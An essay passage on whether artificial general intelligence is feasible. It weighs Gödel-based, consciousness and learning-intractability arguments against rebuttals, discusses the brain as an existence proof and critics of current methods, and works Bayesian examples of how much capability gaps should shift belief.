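If A(k, k) stopped, it would have established that Cₖ(k) never stops. But A(k, k) and Cₖ(k) are the same computation, so that would be a contradiction. So Cₖ(k) never stops, and A can't establish this. We have just established it, so human mathematicians seem able to do something that A cannot.

The weak point is the assumption that we know A is sound. If a mathematician's brain follows a procedure too complicated for anyone to check, she can't be sure that it never errs, and the last step fails. Penrose has further arguments against this objection, and Bishop notes that logicians still disagree about where the fallacy lies, if there is one. Turing had already given a simpler reply in 1950. He wrote that although mathematicians have proved that any particular machine has limits, nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of them.

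Bishop's own argument, "Dancing with Pixies", is about consciousness. A digital counter can stand in for a machine that cycles through three states if we decide that 000000 represents the first state, 000001 the second, 000002 the third, 000003 the first again, and so on. A more complicated program's run on a known input is also just a sequence of states, so we can match it to the readings of a large enough counter or even to the changing states of a rock. If going through the right states were enough for feeling, the rock would have feelings too. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no machine is conscious just because it runs a program. Critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers reply that a real program, unlike the rock, would also have responded properly to inputs it never received.

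Even if all three arguments are sound, they have little bearing on a general AI defined by what it can do. Searle assumes a program that answers questions as well as a native speaker, so he grants the ability that sceptics about general AI deny. Consciousness and intelligence may also be separable, as Koch holds. The Gödel argument concerns an ability, but a very specialised one that most people don't exercise either. Bishop predicts that machines without understanding will remain unable to carry knowledge from one field to another, but none of the three arguments proves this. A single language model that translates, writes programs and works out the rules of unfamiliar games is evidence against his prediction.

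### An attempted proof about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim that building a human-like mind by training on data would take an impossibly long time. They support this with a formal proof, which the other cases lack. They find it useful to think of human thought as a form of computation, so they don't object to machines in principle.

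They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed length, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε.

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set that would be suitable in situation s, and ε is a small margin. If 5 out of 100 behaviours would be suitable, a random choice is right 5% of the time, and her program only has to do slightly better. By the theorem, even this is intractable, meaning the time needed grows too fast for any computer to keep up. For example, if the work doubled with every extra bit in the description of a situation, a 100-bit description would take about 10³⁰ steps, or 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online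 journal of Dutch studies, reports the important qualification that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

The proof links Dr Ingenia's task to a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. The problem is to tell whether some short program predicts a set of examples perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. A fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would solve this problem too, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the program it produced beat a coin toss.

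Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. The examples in the hard problem can follow almost any pattern, but Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and the photographs they look at are highly structured. Her method might exploit such regularities and fail on the arbitrary patterns of the hard problem, since many problems are hard in general but easy in particular cases. It would then not solve the hard problem, and there would be no contradiction.

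Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof's mathematics refers to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" and prove that no network can learn to classify those, which networks learned to do in 2012. He also notes that the same reasoning would make it intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. This second example avoids the objection a defender might raise to the first, that networks don't label photographs in a fully human way.

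People can carry out complicated procedures, some of which may be impossible to learn from examples, and one could try to repair the proof on that basis. For example, nobody could learn to predict the messages of a person who encrypts them with a secret random key. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't an interesting failure, and that no human observer could predict the messages either. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Perhaps nobody will ever find a learning method with the right built-in assumptions, but the proof doesn't show this. Even a repaired version would only cover machines that learn from examples of human behaviour.

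### The brain as an existence proof

People often answer claims that general AI is impossible by pointing out that general intelligence already exists. The brain is a physical object, so some arrangement of matter can be generally intelligent. The same reasoning applies to recognition. People who argue from the gap cite a five-year-old's skill as evidence against machines, but that skill also proves that about a kilogram of tissue can recognize things that well.

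How much this comparison proves depends on two assumptions about minds and machines. The first is that the brain produces intelligence without help from an immaterial soul. Someone who believes in such a soul has a consistent reason to reject the comparison, though a recognition test could not support that reason. The second is that people could build something that works as the brain does. Searle accepted this, since he called our bodies and brains machines. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain is not a machine of any kind. Rapaport thinks the answer depends on what one means by "machine", and notes that in Turing's time people practically defined machines as things that don't think.

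A further question is whether a program on a digital computer can do everything the brain does that matters for intelligence. Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but thinks conscious thought involves something no program can compute. Few neuroscientists have found evidence of a process that can't be computed, but the existence of brains doesn't rule one out. If Penrose is right, artificial general intelligence would need a different sort of machine, much as Dreyfus believed in 1965.

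The existence of brains also doesn't show how much general AI would cost or how long it would take to build. The Sun proves that nuclear fusion can release energy, and physicists have known this for about a century, but no fusion power station supplies electricity to a grid. So the brain is a good reply to the claim that general AI is impossible in principle, but not to the claim that nobody will manage to build it.

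### A fault in the method

Many of the best-known critics of current AI take a position between optimism and the view that general AI is infeasible. They treat gaps as evidence against a particular way of building machines. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, for example, Chollet describes deep learning models as big curves fitted to large amounts of data, says that they struggle to adapt to novelty, and then discusses what human-level general intelligence would require. Rapaport similarly thinks that Landgrebe and Smith's argument shows at best that neural networks trained on statistics won't be enough by themselves.

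Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and acting. He wants machines to learn from video how the world changes, and left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company to work on this. Marcus favours systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In 2025 he argued that language models' gains from running computer code supported his view, since code consists of both. The large gains on BabyVision from using Python fit that view.

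Melanie Mitchell has concentrated on whether models that score well grasp the concepts being tested. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave models simpler puzzles similar to ARC and asked them to state the rule they had used. When the puzzles were given as text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did. When the puzzles were given as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, though the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate or understate a model's grasp of a concept.

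The view that the method is at fault has a good precedent, because neural networks succeeded at recognition after hand-written rules had failed. It is also easier to test than a claim about all machines, since researchers can compare rival methods on the same data. The results so far don't clearly favour any one alternative. V-JEPA2, which builds on LeCun's ideas, learned much less physics from children's recordings than the Stanford model did, although both learn by predicting video. It is also hard to say when a method has changed. A 2026 system that reasons in words, writes a program and inspects the result is still built around a language model, so its success could be evidence for the old method or for the hybrid that Marcus recommended.

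A critic can't use the same gap in recognition to show both that engineers need a different method and that every method will fail.

### How much a gap should change one's mind

Probability gives a way to measure how strongly a gap supports the conclusion that general AI is infeasible. The figures in this example are invented, and only the reasoning matters. Suppose that someone starts out 10% sure that nobody will ever be able to build general AI. If that is so, she takes it as certain that there is a gap in recognition today. If general AI is feasible but unfinished, she expects a gap with a probability of 0.9, since engineers might have solved recognition before the rest. Once she learns that there is a gap, her probability that general AI is infeasible should be

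(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.91 ≈ 0.11.

Her confidence has risen only from 10% to 11%. The increase depends on how much more likely the gap is if general AI is infeasible than if it is merely unfinished, and here the ratio is only 1 to 0.9. The size of the gap doesn't appear in the calculation. Moravec's account is a reason to think the ratio is that close to even, because it leads us to expect children to see better than machines for a long time even if machines eventually catch up.

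Now suppose that machines close a gap that experts had called permanent. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen is a real case of this kind. Such gaps can close even if general AI is infeasible, because one ability is not all of them, but it should happen less often. With a probability of 0.2 if general AI is infeasible and 0.6 if it is feasible, the new result is

(0.11 × 0.2) / (0.11 × 0.2 + 0.89 × 0.6) = 0.022 / 0.556 ≈ 0.04.

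Her confidence falls to about 4%. Someone who starts at 50% would rise to 53% and then fall to 27%, so the starting point affects the numbers but not the direction of each change.

A sceptic may reasonably object that gaps in narrow abilities are just as likely to close whether or not general AI is feasible. But then they are also just as likely to stay open in both cases, so an open gap is no evidence of infeasibility. Anyone who does treat open gaps as evidence against feasibility has to treat their later closing as evidence for it.

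Ten independent gaps, each with the same ratio of 1 to 0.9, would raise the initial 10% to about 24%. But trouble with mazes, tangled lines and piles of blocks may all come from a single weakness in how current models process images, in which case they count as little more than one gap.

Strong evidence would be something that is likely if general AI is infeasible and unlikely otherwise. A sound proof that no program can have some ability, together with proof that people have it and that general intelligence requires it, would show that general AI is infeasible on digital computers. Without a proof, the best evidence would be a long plateau, in which scores on a necessary ability stayed level for decades although researchers tried very different methods with far more data and computing power. If such a plateau had a probability of 0.5 if general AI is infeasible and 0.05 if it is feasible,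 it would raise the probability of infeasibility from the initial 10% to about 53%. No such plateau has appeared in recognition so far. Even on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where people are still far ahead, newer versions of the same models have mostly scored much higher than older ones.
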